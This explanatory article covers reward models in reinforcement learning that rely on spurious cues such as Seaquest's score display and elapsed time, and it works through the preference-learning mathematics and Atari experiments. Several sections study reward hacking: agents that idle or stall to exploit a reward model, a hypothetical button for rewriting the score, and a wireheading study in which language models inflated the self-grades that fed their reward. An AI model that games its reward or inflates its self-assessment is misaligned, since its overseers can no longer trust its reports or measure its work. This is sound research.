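# Learned reward models that rely on score displays, time cues and other spurious correlates

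## How reward models are trained and how a coincidental cue gets in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run of behaviour, or trajectory, often with later rewards weighted slightly less. Training changes the policy to increase the return.

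In a video game, the reward can be the points, which a designer can write in a line of code. It is unclear how to write a reward for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In such cases, designers can use a reward model, a neural network that estimates the reward from what the agent observes, often together with the action. People supply examples, the network fits them, and the agent then trains on the network's output instead of the true reward, which is the reward the designers intend. Researchers mostly study reward models on benchmark tasks whose true reward they know. They hide it from the learner and use it at the end to grade the policy.

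A reward model can fit its training examples partly by using a cue that merely accompanies good behaviour. In simulated robot tasks and the old Atari console games used as a standard test, researchers have found reward models that respond to the passing of time, the speed of a joint, the colour of an object or the score on the screen, as in the submarine game Seaquest. Relying on such a cue does no harm on data like the training data, and testing on that data doesn't reveal the problem. It becomes harmful when reinforcement learning optimises an agent against the model, often for a million steps or more.

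### Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

Regression is the most direct way to train a reward model. Each training example pairs a state, or a transition from one state to the next, with its true reward, and training adjusts the network to reduce the gap (normally the squared gap) between its output and that reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this for the games Seaquest and Breakout. The input was four successive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and the label was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. The models still came to depend on incidental features, which Michaud and colleagues found striking because exact labels should give a more faithful reward model than noisy human opinions do.

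Outside benchmarks, there is usually no exact reward label to train on, but people can often tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano's team at OpenAI and DeepMind had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better clip, which took them three to five seconds per pair. The reward model trained on these choices as they came in, while the policy trained on the reward model. Each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human work.

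To turn the answers into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from the results of pairwise contests. Write R̂(A) for the predicted return of clip A, that is, the sum of the reward model's outputs over the clip. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)]

Only the difference between the two predicted returns counts. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. (Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.) Training then adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss

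loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ]

where the sum runs over all the pairs in the data, and μ is 1 if the judge preferred A, 0 if the judge preferred B and ½ for a tie. A pair adds little to the loss when the model gave a high probability to the clip that the judge picked (0.13 at a probability of 0.88) and a lot when it gave a high probability to the other clip (2.13).

Later work has mostly kept this loss and varied the data. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) ranked a handful of trajectories from worst to best, sampled short pieces from them at random, and gave each piece the rank of its trajectory. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer.

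In all these schemes, the label applies to the whole clip and doesn't show which frames, or which feature of those frames, led to the preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, say that each comparison gives at most one bit of information. In their example, a robot arm should pick up a box large enough to store toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. The judge always prefers the large box. A reward model that uses only colour gets every training label right, but it fails when the large box is blue and the small one is red.

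Demonstrations are the remaining source of labels. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is near-optimal. Adversarial imitation, a popular related method, trains a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network mistakes for the demonstrator's.

### Causes, correlates and noise behind a label

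Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, drew preference learning as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four kinds of ingredient besides the rewards and the labels:

- Causal features, x, determine the true reward. For a robot arm that has to reach a target, the distance between hand and target is one.
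- Nuisance features, z, are part of the reward model's input but have no effect on the true reward. In the same task, the speed of the arm's joints is one.
- Unobserved features, u, affect the true reward but are missing from the reward model's input.
- Noise, η, stands for the judge's mistakes and biases, which affect the label and leave the true reward alone.

In the causal diagram, the true reward depends on x (and on u, where there is any) but not on z. The preference label depends on the true rewards of both trajectories and on η. The reward model nonetheless receives both x and z, and it is trained only to reproduce the labels. According to Tien and colleagues, z may correlate with x in the data because the two share a cause or because of how the trajectories were collected.

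A spurious correlate is an input that correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not determine it. (The broader term "distractor feature" covers any input on which the true reward does not depend, whether or not the two correlate.) The correlation can be perfect, as in the red box example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, explicitly allows for spurious correlations with a coefficient of one. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a spurious correlate instead of the cause.

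The term "causal confusion" comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), whose paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* studied policies that copy an expert directly, without a reward model. They describe a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network ends up braking when the light is on. Their experiments showed that testing on held-out demonstrations reveals little about this problem. In the table-tennis game Pong, they printed a code for the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. Policies that saw the code predicted the expert's moves on held-out demonstrations better than policies that did not, but scored worse when playing the game. Michaud and colleagues applied the brake-light example to rewards, suggesting that an agent that infers a reward from watching human drivers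 could attach the reward to braking with the light on.

The brake light and the score display are both by-products of the event that matters, so they are almost guaranteed to accompany it. Other correlations arise because the recorded trajectories cover a narrow range of behavior. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a small grid world in which the agent has to walk to a goal cell while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every recorded run goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

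Tien and colleagues call the resulting failure reward misidentification. They define it as learning a reward that achieves low test error but leads to poor performance under the true reward when reinforcement learning optimises a policy for it. Because this definition depends on the outcome, reward misidentification is not the same as causal confusion. A reward model can depend on the wrong feature and still train a good policy, as Michaud and colleagues found in their own grid world. It can also misuse a genuine cause. In one of Tien's tasks, a robot feeds a patient, and the reward model used the signed distance from spoon to mouth instead of the absolute distance, so a spoon behind the patient's head earned more reward than one at the lips.

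### A worked example with two features

Suppose that an agent should collect coins, and that a lamp flashes whenever it picks one up. Let x be the number of coins in a clip and z the number of flashes. The true return is x. The reward model is as simple as can be:

predicted return = w₁·x + w₂·z

The right weights are (1, 0). In every recorded clip, the number of coins, x, equals the number of flashes, z. The table applies three different pairs of weights to a comparison between a clip with three coins and three flashes and a clip with one of each. The last two columns give the predicted return of two new trajectories: one with five coins and five flashes, and one in which the agent has found the lamp's switch and flips it twelve times without touching a coin.

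| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Predicted returns of the two training clips | Probability that the three-coin clip wins | Honest run (x = 5, z = 5) | Switch run (x = 0, z = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 0.881 | 5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 and 1 | 0.881 | 5 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.881 | 5 | 12 |

All three models make the same prediction for the training pair and for any other pair with x = z. So does every other model whose weights add up to 1, including (2, −1), which penalises the lamp. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each of these models has an average loss of 0.365 on pairs like the one in the table, which is the lowest possible. Holding back some of the clips as a test set, or collecting ten times as many in the same way, would not help distinguish the models, because those clips have x = z too. Yet two of the three models in the table rate the switch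 run, which is worth nothing, above the honest run.

Which weights come out is up to the training procedure. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the model's error, P − μ, times the difference between the two clips in the corresponding feature. Since x and z always differ by the same amount, both weights receive the same push at every step. Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore keeps them equal and settles at (0.5, 0.5), where the predicted probability matches the judges' actual rate. (If the judges never err, both weights keep growing in step until some penalty on large weights stops them, and the switch run still beats the honest one by 6 to 5.)

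The trained reward model depends on its starting weights, because training preserves the initial gap between them. A model that starts at (0.3, −0.3) ends at (0.8, 0.2) and gives the switch run 2.4, while one that starts at (−0.3, 0.3) ends at (0.2, 0.8) and gives it 9.6. Whether flipping the switch scores higher than collecting coins therefore depends on the random initialisation. Something similar happens with real networks. When Chen and colleagues repeated their training runs with five random seeds each, the ranking of the methods depended on how many of each method's five runs learned to reward the spurious goal.

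The scale of the inputs also matters. If the lamp flashes twice per coin, so that z = 2x, gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.2 on coins and 0.4 on flashes, and the lamp accounts for four fifths of every predicted return.

Real data rarely have x = z throughout. A few clips will show a coin without a flash or a flash without a coin. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that such examples are enough, on average, for linear regression to learn the right weights if there is no penalty on them. A ridge penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, moves some of the weight to the spurious feature, because splitting the weight between two correlated inputs gives a smaller penalty (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, against 1² + 0² = 1). Bombari and Mondelli also showed that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range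 where reliance on the spurious feature is above zero and still rising with the penalty. Someone who tunes the penalty on held-out data will therefore choose a model that uses the cue, because the cue helps on that data.

The proof covers only linear models on Gaussian data, not deep reward models, though the paper's experiments on small image datasets agree with it. The practice it describes is common in reward learning. Christiano and colleagues adjusted a penalty of this kind to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, and Tien and colleagues chose theirs by performance on a validation set.

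Comparisons can in principle rule out a coincidental cue if they cover enough behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited comparisons would reveal if the judges' errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Comparisons of all possible pieces of behaviour, down to single transitions, would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons of whole trajectories alone, from the usual starting states, would leave open the rewards of transitions that no such trajectory reaches, plus a kind of bonus (potential shaping) that does not affect which policy is best. In the coin example, the data contain no trajectories where the lamp flashes without a coin. Such trajectories are possible, but because none was recorded, the labels do not constrain their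 reward.

### Why the policy ends up where the model is wrong

As long as behaviour stays within x = z, the weight on the lamp is harmless. Reinforcement learning does not keep it there, because it changes the policy in whatever direction raises the predicted return. Under the weights (0.5, 0.5), a flash on its own gets half the predicted reward of a coin with its flash, so flipping the switch yields more once the agent can do it more than twice in the time it takes to fetch a coin. A policy that starts out acting roughly at random will occasionally flip the switch, collect the predicted reward, and flip it more often after the next update. The states that the policy visits drift away from those in the reward model's training data, which is an instance of distribution shift.

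A good test score also offers little protection, because a test averages the model's errors over ordinary clips. Optimisation searches all the behaviour within the agent's reach for the highest predicted return, so it is more likely to select a trajectory that the model badly overrates than one that it rates correctly. Behaviour that the model misjudges can be too rare to affect the test average much and still become what the agent does all the time. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, training on a misidentified reward drove the policy off the reward model's training distribution, to behaviour with high predicted and low true reward. Their reward models even scored that behaviour above the behaviour of a policy trained on the true reward, which rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning had merely failed to find the good policy.

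New comparisons can correct the model if they include the new behaviour. Suppose that a judge compares the switch run with the honest run and prefers the honest one. The model with weights (0.5, 0.5) had given that choice a probability of only 0.27, so its error is large. The honest run has five more coins and seven fewer flashes, so the gradient step raises the weight on coins in proportion to 5 and lowers the weight on the lamp in proportion to 7. Clips with x = z, however many, could not move the two weights in opposite directions. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, on clips from the current policy, and reported that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues completed the comparisons before the policy began to train, so this correction could not happen.

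### Bad hand-written rewards and goal misgeneralization

A hand-written reward can also go wrong, but then the designers wrote the flawed rule themselves, and no labels or training data are involved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such flawed specifications from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct throughout training but the policy learns a wrong goal that earned just as much reward as the intended one in the training situations.

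The remedies therefore differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a policy that heads for the corner does almost as well as one that heads for the cheese. The paper's remedy is to train more often in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, which assumes that the reward signal in those mazes is reliable. That assumption fails when the reward model is misidentified, so more training in rooms where the lamp has a switch would only reinforce flipping the switch.

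## Reward models that read the on-screen score

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The screen shows the score, which goes up with every hit. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on this game and looked for the parts of the screen that its predictions depended on. They were surprised to find that the predictions depended most consistently on the score display.

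Michaud and colleagues trained their reward model on data from an expert policy playing the game. The model is a convolutional network, a standard type of image model that slides small filters across a picture. They write it as R(s′) because its only input is s′, the state after a transition, without the previous state or the action. Each state is a stack of four frames, so the network can still detect movement.

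They trained a second model in the same way on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out blocks. For both models they drew occlusion maps, which show how much blurring each region of the screen changes the predicted reward. The Breakout model depended most on the ball's position, which makes sense because the reward is certainly 0 when the ball is nowhere near the blocks and probably 1 when it is close to them and moving towards them. Breakout also displays a score, but the model did not depend on it.

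### Why the display gives the reward away only in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues found that the explanation is a difference in timing. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as it gives the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. The table follows a point scored at step t through the four frames the network receives (oldest first). "Old" and "new" stand for the score before and after the point.

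| Step | Reward label | Score in the four Seaquest frames | Score in the four Breakout frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| t − 1 | 0 | old, old, old, old | old, old, old, old |
| t | 1 | old, old, old, new | old, old, old, old |
| t + 1 | 0 | old, old, new, new | old, old, old, new |
| t + 2 | 0 | old, new, new, new | old, old, new, new |

In Seaquest, the score digits change between the previous frame and the newest one exactly when the label is 1. The network can therefore predict the reward with a filter that subtracts one frame from the other in the corner that shows the score, without recognizing the digits. Learning to detect the hits themselves is much harder, because a torpedo can hit a fish or a submarine almost anywhere on the screen. In Breakout, the digits change after the label has already returned to 0, so the change doesn't help predict the reward and the network has to use the ball.

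This protection depends on each label belonging to a single step. When labels apply to whole clips, as they do in preference comparisons, a point scored at any step except the last changes the display before the clip ends. In a 50-step clip, the display therefore shows any point scored in the first 49 steps. A Breakout model trained on comparisons could add up the changes in the score almost as well as a Seaquest model could, with each reward arriving one step late.

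The occlusion maps show that the Seaquest model depends on the score area. It is a plausible inference from the timing and the labels that the model responds to a change in the digits, but the maps cannot confirm this because blurring the score area hides both the digits and any change in them. Michaud and colleagues did not test the inference directly by giving the model edited frames in which only the digits change.

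### What hiding the score did

They did run the opposite test, removing the score from both games and giving the resulting frames to the reward models they had trained with the score displayed. The Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, with 0 and 1 at the right moments, but the Seaquest model's became far noisier.

The result with noise is slightly odd, because a model that used only the digits would have had nothing to respond to, and its output should have gone flat. The network may also have learned something about fish and torpedoes, or it may have reacted erratically to a kind of screen that was absent from its training data. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

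To test how this affected an agent, Michaud and colleagues trained policies for 10 million time steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained some policies on the true reward and others on the output of the reward model, with the score either shown or removed. The reward model itself had always been trained with the score shown. The table gives true returns, and its last column is the fourth divided by the third.

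| Game | Score display | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The learned reward did worse than the true reward in all four conditions, but the score display does not obviously explain why. With the score shown, the learned reward got about 40% of the way to the true reward's result in both games, although the Breakout model used the ball and the Seaquest model used the score. If anything, the Seaquest policy should have done better, because a perfect detector of score changes would reproduce the true reward exactly. Something else must have held both policies back. One possible cause is that the models had trained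 only on an expert's play and then had to judge a beginner's. Another is that small errors on ordinary frames add up, since scoring frames are rare. An agent that scores once every 50 steps earns 1 for the hit, and a constant error of 0.02 per step would give it another 1 over the same 50 steps for doing nothing.

Removing the score also reduced the returns of policies trained on the true reward, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. These policies used no reward model, so the drop must come from the policies themselves, which also had to play without seeing the score, or from chance differences between training runs. Michaud and colleagues do not explain it. The learned reward in Breakout is a useful check because removing the score did not change the model's predictions, yet the policy's return fell by 37%.

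The Seaquest result is surprisingly mild by comparison. When the score was removed, the policy trained on the noisy learned reward lost 24%, about half the loss of the policy trained on the true reward. If the reward model had depended critically on the score, its policy should have fallen further behind the one trained on the true reward, but it caught up a little. Michaud and colleagues cautiously say that the Seaquest model without its main feature can still train a policy that is better than random, and they call the result "somewhat comparable" to what the model achieved with the score present.

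An agent can learn a useful policy from a noisy reward. If the predicted reward is still higher on average when the submarine hits something, the agent can learn to hit things. Michaud and colleagues also point out that some large changes to a reward, such as multiplying all of it by a big constant, don't affect behaviour, while a small change that swaps the best and second-best states can affect it a great deal.

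This evidence consists of eight returns, one per condition. Michaud and colleagues don't report their spread or say how many training runs each is based on. The learning curves for their grid world have confidence intervals, but these reflect the limited number of test episodes, not differences between runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between random seeds, so the rise from 41% to 58% in Seaquest could be due to chance. The large gap between true and learned reward is less likely to be, because it appears in all four cases.

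A reward model can do about as well without seeing the score. Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives, trained reward models on ranked play, and reported an average return of 747.3 in Seaquest and 221.3 in Breakout. Both are higher than Michaud's learned-reward figures with the score shown, and the Seaquest policy beat the best demonstration in its training data, which had scored 600. The comparison with Michaud is rough because Brown's numbers are the best of three random seeds, and the demonstrations, labels and length of training all differed.

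Michaud and colleagues presented their study at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020 and released their code. As of October 2026, no replication of the Seaquest experiment appears to have been published. Repeating the experiment with ten seeds per condition, and with the score hidden separately from the reward model and from the policy, would settle most of the doubts above.

### Score change and score level

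A reward model can detect that the displayed score has changed, as the Seaquest model seems to do, or it can respond to how high the score is. These two uses have very different consequences.

Write r_t for the points gained at step t and S_t for the score displayed after it, so that S_t = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_t. A model that pays the change in the score gives S_t − S_{t−1} = r_t at every step. Over a game of T steps, these payments add up to the final score, S_T, which is the true return. (In the Atari study a scoring step has the label 1, however many points it brings, so a change detector there counts hits.)

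A model that pays the level gives S_t at every step. Its predicted return is

S_1 + S_2 + … + S_T = r_1·T + r_2·(T − 1) + … + r_T·1

A point gained at the first step is paid T times, because it stays on the display until the game ends, and a point gained at the last step is paid once. Steps in which the agent does nothing are paid as well. Here are four games under the two models:

| Game | Length in steps | Predicted return, change model | Predicted return, level model |
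|---|---|---|---|
| A point in each of the first 10 steps, then nothing | 100 | 10 | 955 |
| Nothing, then a point in each of the last 10 steps | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| A point every fourth step | 100 | 25 | 1,225 |
| A point in each of the first 10 steps, then hiding | 300 | 10 | 2,955 |

Under the level model, a player who scores ten points and then hides for 290 steps gets more than twice the reward of a player who scores 25 points and dies at step 100. An agent trained with this model would learn to score early and then stay out of danger for as long as possible.

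The table adds up rewards without discounting. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, and then the level model looks much less strange. Let G be the discounted true return, the sum of γ^t·r_t over the game. The discounted return under the level model works out as

[G − γ^(T+1)·S_T] / (1 − γ)

The division by 1 − γ scales everything equally, so it does not affect which policy is best. The rest is the true return minus a penalty for ending the game, which equals the final score discounted to the moment after the end. In a game that never ends, the penalty vanishes, and rewarding the score level leads to the same best policy as rewarding the points gained. If the agent can lose the game, the penalty grows with the score. With 1,000 points on the display, a shot that earns one point but adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying at once is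 no longer worth taking, even before counting the future points the agent would lose by dying, which also matter under the true reward.

Whether a network learns to reward the level of the score or a change in it depends on the labels. Michaud's labels refer to single steps, and the height of the score is a poor guide to whether a particular step brings a point, so these labels favour the change. Rankings of whole games favour the level. Brown and colleagues took pairs of short pieces from two ranked games and made sure that the piece from the better game started no earlier than the piece from the worse one. If the better player is ahead throughout, the piece from the better game always shows the higher score. A model that rewards the level would then get every such label right, while a model that rewards the change would get some wrong, because a weaker player will sometimes score more within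 a stretch of 50 to 100 observations.

Brown and colleagues masked the score, so their reward model could not read it. They chose their pairing rule because it worked better than random pairs, and suspected this was partly because it encourages rewards that keep rising as the game goes on. Without the mask, the score would have been the easiest rising signal on the screen for the model to use. The one-step delay in Breakout's score display would not have prevented this, since a score that is one step out of date differs little from the current one.

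Editing the frames would show whether a reward model has learned to respond to changes in the score or to its level. If all four frames show the same high score and nothing else notable is happening, a model that responds to changes should predict 0, and one that responds to the level should predict a high reward.

### The objection that the score is the true reward

The score display is an excellent input for producing a good Seaquest player. Points define the reward in these games, so a model that detects score changes has arguably learned what it was supposed to learn. The policy can't exploit the display, because no joystick movement changes the digits without earning points. The cue should also stay reliable in positions the expert never reached, where a model that relies on the appearance of fish and torpedoes could easily go wrong.

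Atari games already supply a reward, so researchers train reward models on them to test whether their methods would work on tasks without a score, such as cleaning a table. If the network can infer the reward from the on-screen score, the experiment only tests whether it can detect a change in a few pixels. Two methods could then get the same result even if one is far better at judging play, and they could appear to need far fewer labels than they would on a task with no score display. Michaud and colleagues therefore recommend removing the score whenever Atari games are used to test reward learning.

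*seals* is a suite of environments for testing methods that learn what a task is from people. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the developers removed side channels of reward information from the simulated robot tasks and gave the Atari games a constant length. They also note that most of the Atari environments include the score in their observations.

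The objection also fails to distinguish the points from their on-screen display. The game keeps its count in memory, and both the reward and the digits come from that count. Painting over the digits would not change the reward, so by the definition used for other cues, the display is a spurious correlate, even with a perfect correlation. Breakout shows that the points and their display can be out of sync even in normal play, if only by one step.

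The reward model is therefore only as reliable as the score display. When the display is missing, the Seaquest predictions become noise, although the policy got only modestly worse in the one available experiment. A display that the agent can alter, like the lamp with a switch in the coin example, is a more serious problem.

Wireheading means tampering with the signal that measures one's own success. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Africa and Ting show that if an agent can set the observation that determines its reward, and a higher reading always means a higher reward, then manipulating the observation strictly beats doing the task, whatever the discount factor. In a post about the paper, they explain that the agent's ability limits what it can earn honestly, while nothing comparable limits what it can earn by setting its own grade. They conclude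 that wireheading is in this case the correct solution to the problem the agent was given, not a failure to learn.

The behavior encouraged by a reward model that reads the score again depends on whether it rewards changes in the score or the score's level. Suppose a version of Seaquest had a button that rewrites the score digits. Under a change model, the agent's best strategy would be to press the button at every step, for a predicted return of 1,000 over 1,000 steps, compared with 50 for hitting a fish every 20 steps. Under a level model, it would do best to write the highest number that fits on the display once, then focus on staying alive.

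Atari games have no such button, so the Seaquest policies could not have shown this failure. Africa and Ting tested their prediction on language models that grade their own work. The models inflated their grades when the grades fed into the reward. Removing that link reduced the inflation, but the models could still be significantly overconfident about their answers.

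## Reward models that reward elapsed time or survival

Even when the score is hidden, a reward model can use elapsed time as a cue. Time passes whether or not the agent plays well, but in many games better players also last longer. The model can therefore learn to reward survival or the late stages of a game, and an agent trained on it may stall instead of doing the task.

### A constant reward for every step

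A reward model that outputs 0.01 at every step, whatever is on the screen, predicts a return of 9 for a 900-step game and 4 for a 400-step game. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 that the judge prefers the longer game. If the better of two games is always the longer one, this model ranks every pair correctly.

Game length often increases with skill. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, saved a Breakout policy at four stages of training. As its average score rose from 1.9 to 41.2, its average game grew from 203 steps to 1,021.

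Comparing clips of equal length removes any constant per-step reward from the labels. A constant of 0.01, for example, adds 0.5 to the predicted return of every 50-step clip, so the difference between two clips stays the same. The comparisons therefore can't correct the constant, and a designer could add any number b to the reward for every step without changing the predicted probability for any pair. But b affects reinforcement learning, because the agent partly controls how long the game lasts. In a game of T steps, b adds b·T to the predicted return, so a positive b rewards the agent for staying alive and a negative b rewards it for ending the game sooner.

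The constant can be large. In 2019, Brown and colleagues published T-REX, which learns from equally long clips of ranked games. The 2020 study trained five T-REX networks on Breakout and averaged their predictions for several policies, shifting the scale so that the weakest policy had a return of 0. Two excellent policies, which scored 401 and 389, played games of 8,780 and 13,762 steps and had predicted returns of −3,169 and −5,390. A third policy, which never launched the ball and scored 0, played for 99,994 steps and had a predicted return of −39,338. For all three, each step beyond the length of the weakest policy's games lowered the predicted return by between 0.37 and 0.40.

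The agent's reward depends on how the researchers process the reward model's output. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero, noting that the comparisons don't determine the rewards' overall level. T-REX passes each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every step then gives a positive reward, so the agent always gets more reward by continuing than by stopping.

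### Policies that do nothing

The 2020 study introduced Bayesian REX, which compares whole games, so a game's length affects the comparison. The method takes 12 ranked games, which give 66 pairs, and represents the reward as a weighted sum of 64 learned features. It then draws 200,000 sets of weights that fit the rankings and predicts a policy's return by averaging over them. Brown and colleagues also report the 5th percentile of the predicted returns, a pessimistic estimate that 95% of the sampled reward functions exceed.

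Predicted returns rose with game length as well as with skill. If the model gave a small reward for every step, a long, useless game would get a high predicted return. To test for this, the researchers evaluated a policy that never acts. The table compares that policy with the best of the four partly trained policies. The last column is the predicted return divided by game length.

| Game | Policy | True score | Length in steps | Predicted return | Pessimistic estimate | Predicted reward per step |
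|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | trained | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 0.019 |
| Beam Rider | idle | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0.001 |
| Breakout | trained | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 0.014 |
| Breakout | idle | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| Seaquest | trained | 887.6 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 0.025 |
| Seaquest | idle | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0.025 |
| Space Invaders | trained | 598.2 | 848 | 150.5 | 63.8 | 0.177 |
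| Space Invaders | idle | 0 | 504 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 0.037 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy earned far less predicted reward per step than the trained one but lasted 34 times as long, until the emulator timed out. The problem was worse in Seaquest, where all four partly trained policies earned between 0.022 and 0.025 per step, although their scores ranged from 339 to 888. The idle policy earned the same, so for these policies the reward model measured little more than elapsed time. In Space Invaders, an idle player gets shot early, and the model correctly ranked the idle policy last.

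Brown and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic estimate can expose such policies, and in Beam Rider it did. It failed in Seaquest, where the idle policy's pessimistic estimate was more than 30 times the trained policy's. In Breakout, it ranked the idle policy below the trained one, but it ranked a policy that scored 401 far lower still, at −370.2. That policy played much better than any demonstration, so the sampled reward functions disagreed about it. The pessimistic estimate measures how unfamiliar the behaviour is, so it can be low for excellent play as well as for idling.

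Adding a ranked example of idling worked much better. In Seaquest, adding a 3,000-step stretch of idling to the rankings and drawing the weights again lowered the idle policy's predicted return from 2,471.6 to −321.7, below all four trained policies. A constant reward no longer fitted the labels, because at 0.025 per step the added stretch would have had a predicted return of about 74, more than any of the trained policies. In Breakout, adding one idle game at the bottom of the rankings and one game by the 401-point policy at the top led the model to rate both correctly.

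A policy trained on the original Seaquest reward did not learn to idle. The two versions that Brown and colleagues trained scored 606 and 735, while the best demonstration scored 600. Discounting, which the table leaves out, may explain this. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward of 0.025 per step is worth 2.5 at the start of either a 2,265-step game or a 99,994-step game, so the agent gains from survival only when it is within a few hundred steps of dying.

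In Beam Rider, reinforcement learning with an earlier version of Bayesian REX, which lacked some of the pre-training tasks, produced a policy that stalled. It kept pressing left and then right to hold the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. In 2,000 steps, it scored 2.2 points, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 2,135. The finished reward model gave the stalling policy a lower return than the other policy over those 2,000 steps (28.8 against 36.7). But comparing them over the same number of steps removed the stalling policy's main advantage, its longer episodes.

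### Later clips from better games

Clips of equal length can still carry information about time if the clips from better games tend to come later. T-REX's pairing rule ensures this by requiring the start step of the better game's clip, tⱼ, to be no earlier than that of the worse game's clip, tᵢ.

Suppose that the reward model pays k times the step number. The predicted return of the better game's clip then exceeds that of the worse game's clip by

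k · L · (tⱼ − tᵢ)

where L is the length of the clips. Under the pairing rule, this difference is never negative, so a pure clock never puts the wrong clip first. With k = 0.0004, clips of 50 steps and starting points 250 steps apart, the difference is 5 and the probability 0.993 again.

If clips started at random points in games of equal length, the clip with the later start would come from the better game only half the time. When better games last longer, however, random sampling does not remove the time cue. If the worse game lasts 400 steps and the better one 900, the clip from the better game starts later in about 78% of random pairs.

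Brown and colleagues used the rule both to encourage a steadily rising reward and to exclude pairs that compare a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one. In Breakout, the late part might show a half-demolished wall and the early part an intact one, so the intact wall would be labeled better.

The reward model's input is only four frames, with the score hidden and no step counter, so it can track elapsed time only through things on the screen that change as the game goes on. In Breakout, the frames with the lowest predicted reward showed an intact wall, and those with the highest showed a wall with many bricks gone. In Space Invaders, the frames with the lowest predicted reward came from the very start of the game. Using the wall in Breakout to track time is fairly safe, because bricks disappear only when the player hits them.

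The 2020 study by Brown and colleagues pre-trained its features partly on predicting how many steps separated two frames of the same game. In Breakout, several of the resulting features drifted steadily during play and, according to the paper, acted as a measure of elapsed time.

An experiment on Space Invaders shows how survival time affects predicted returns. One of the researchers played the game in several ways, including hiding behind a barrier without shooting. The hiding game lasted 938 steps and had a predicted return of 83.0. A game in which the researcher shot only the aliens in two columns scored 315 points, lasted 728 steps and had a predicted return of 56.2. Over the first 600 steps alone, the predicted returns were 32.4 for the hiding game and 34.6 for the shooting game, and the three highest-scoring games had the three highest predicted returns.

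Brown and colleagues attribute the original error to the length of the games, but their figures suggest that the timing of steps within a game also contributed. The hider, who shot nothing, earned 32.4 in the first 600 steps, or 0.054 per step, and 50.6 in the remaining 338, or 0.150 per step, which is almost three times the earlier rate. This is one game by one player, so the ratio is only a rough indication.

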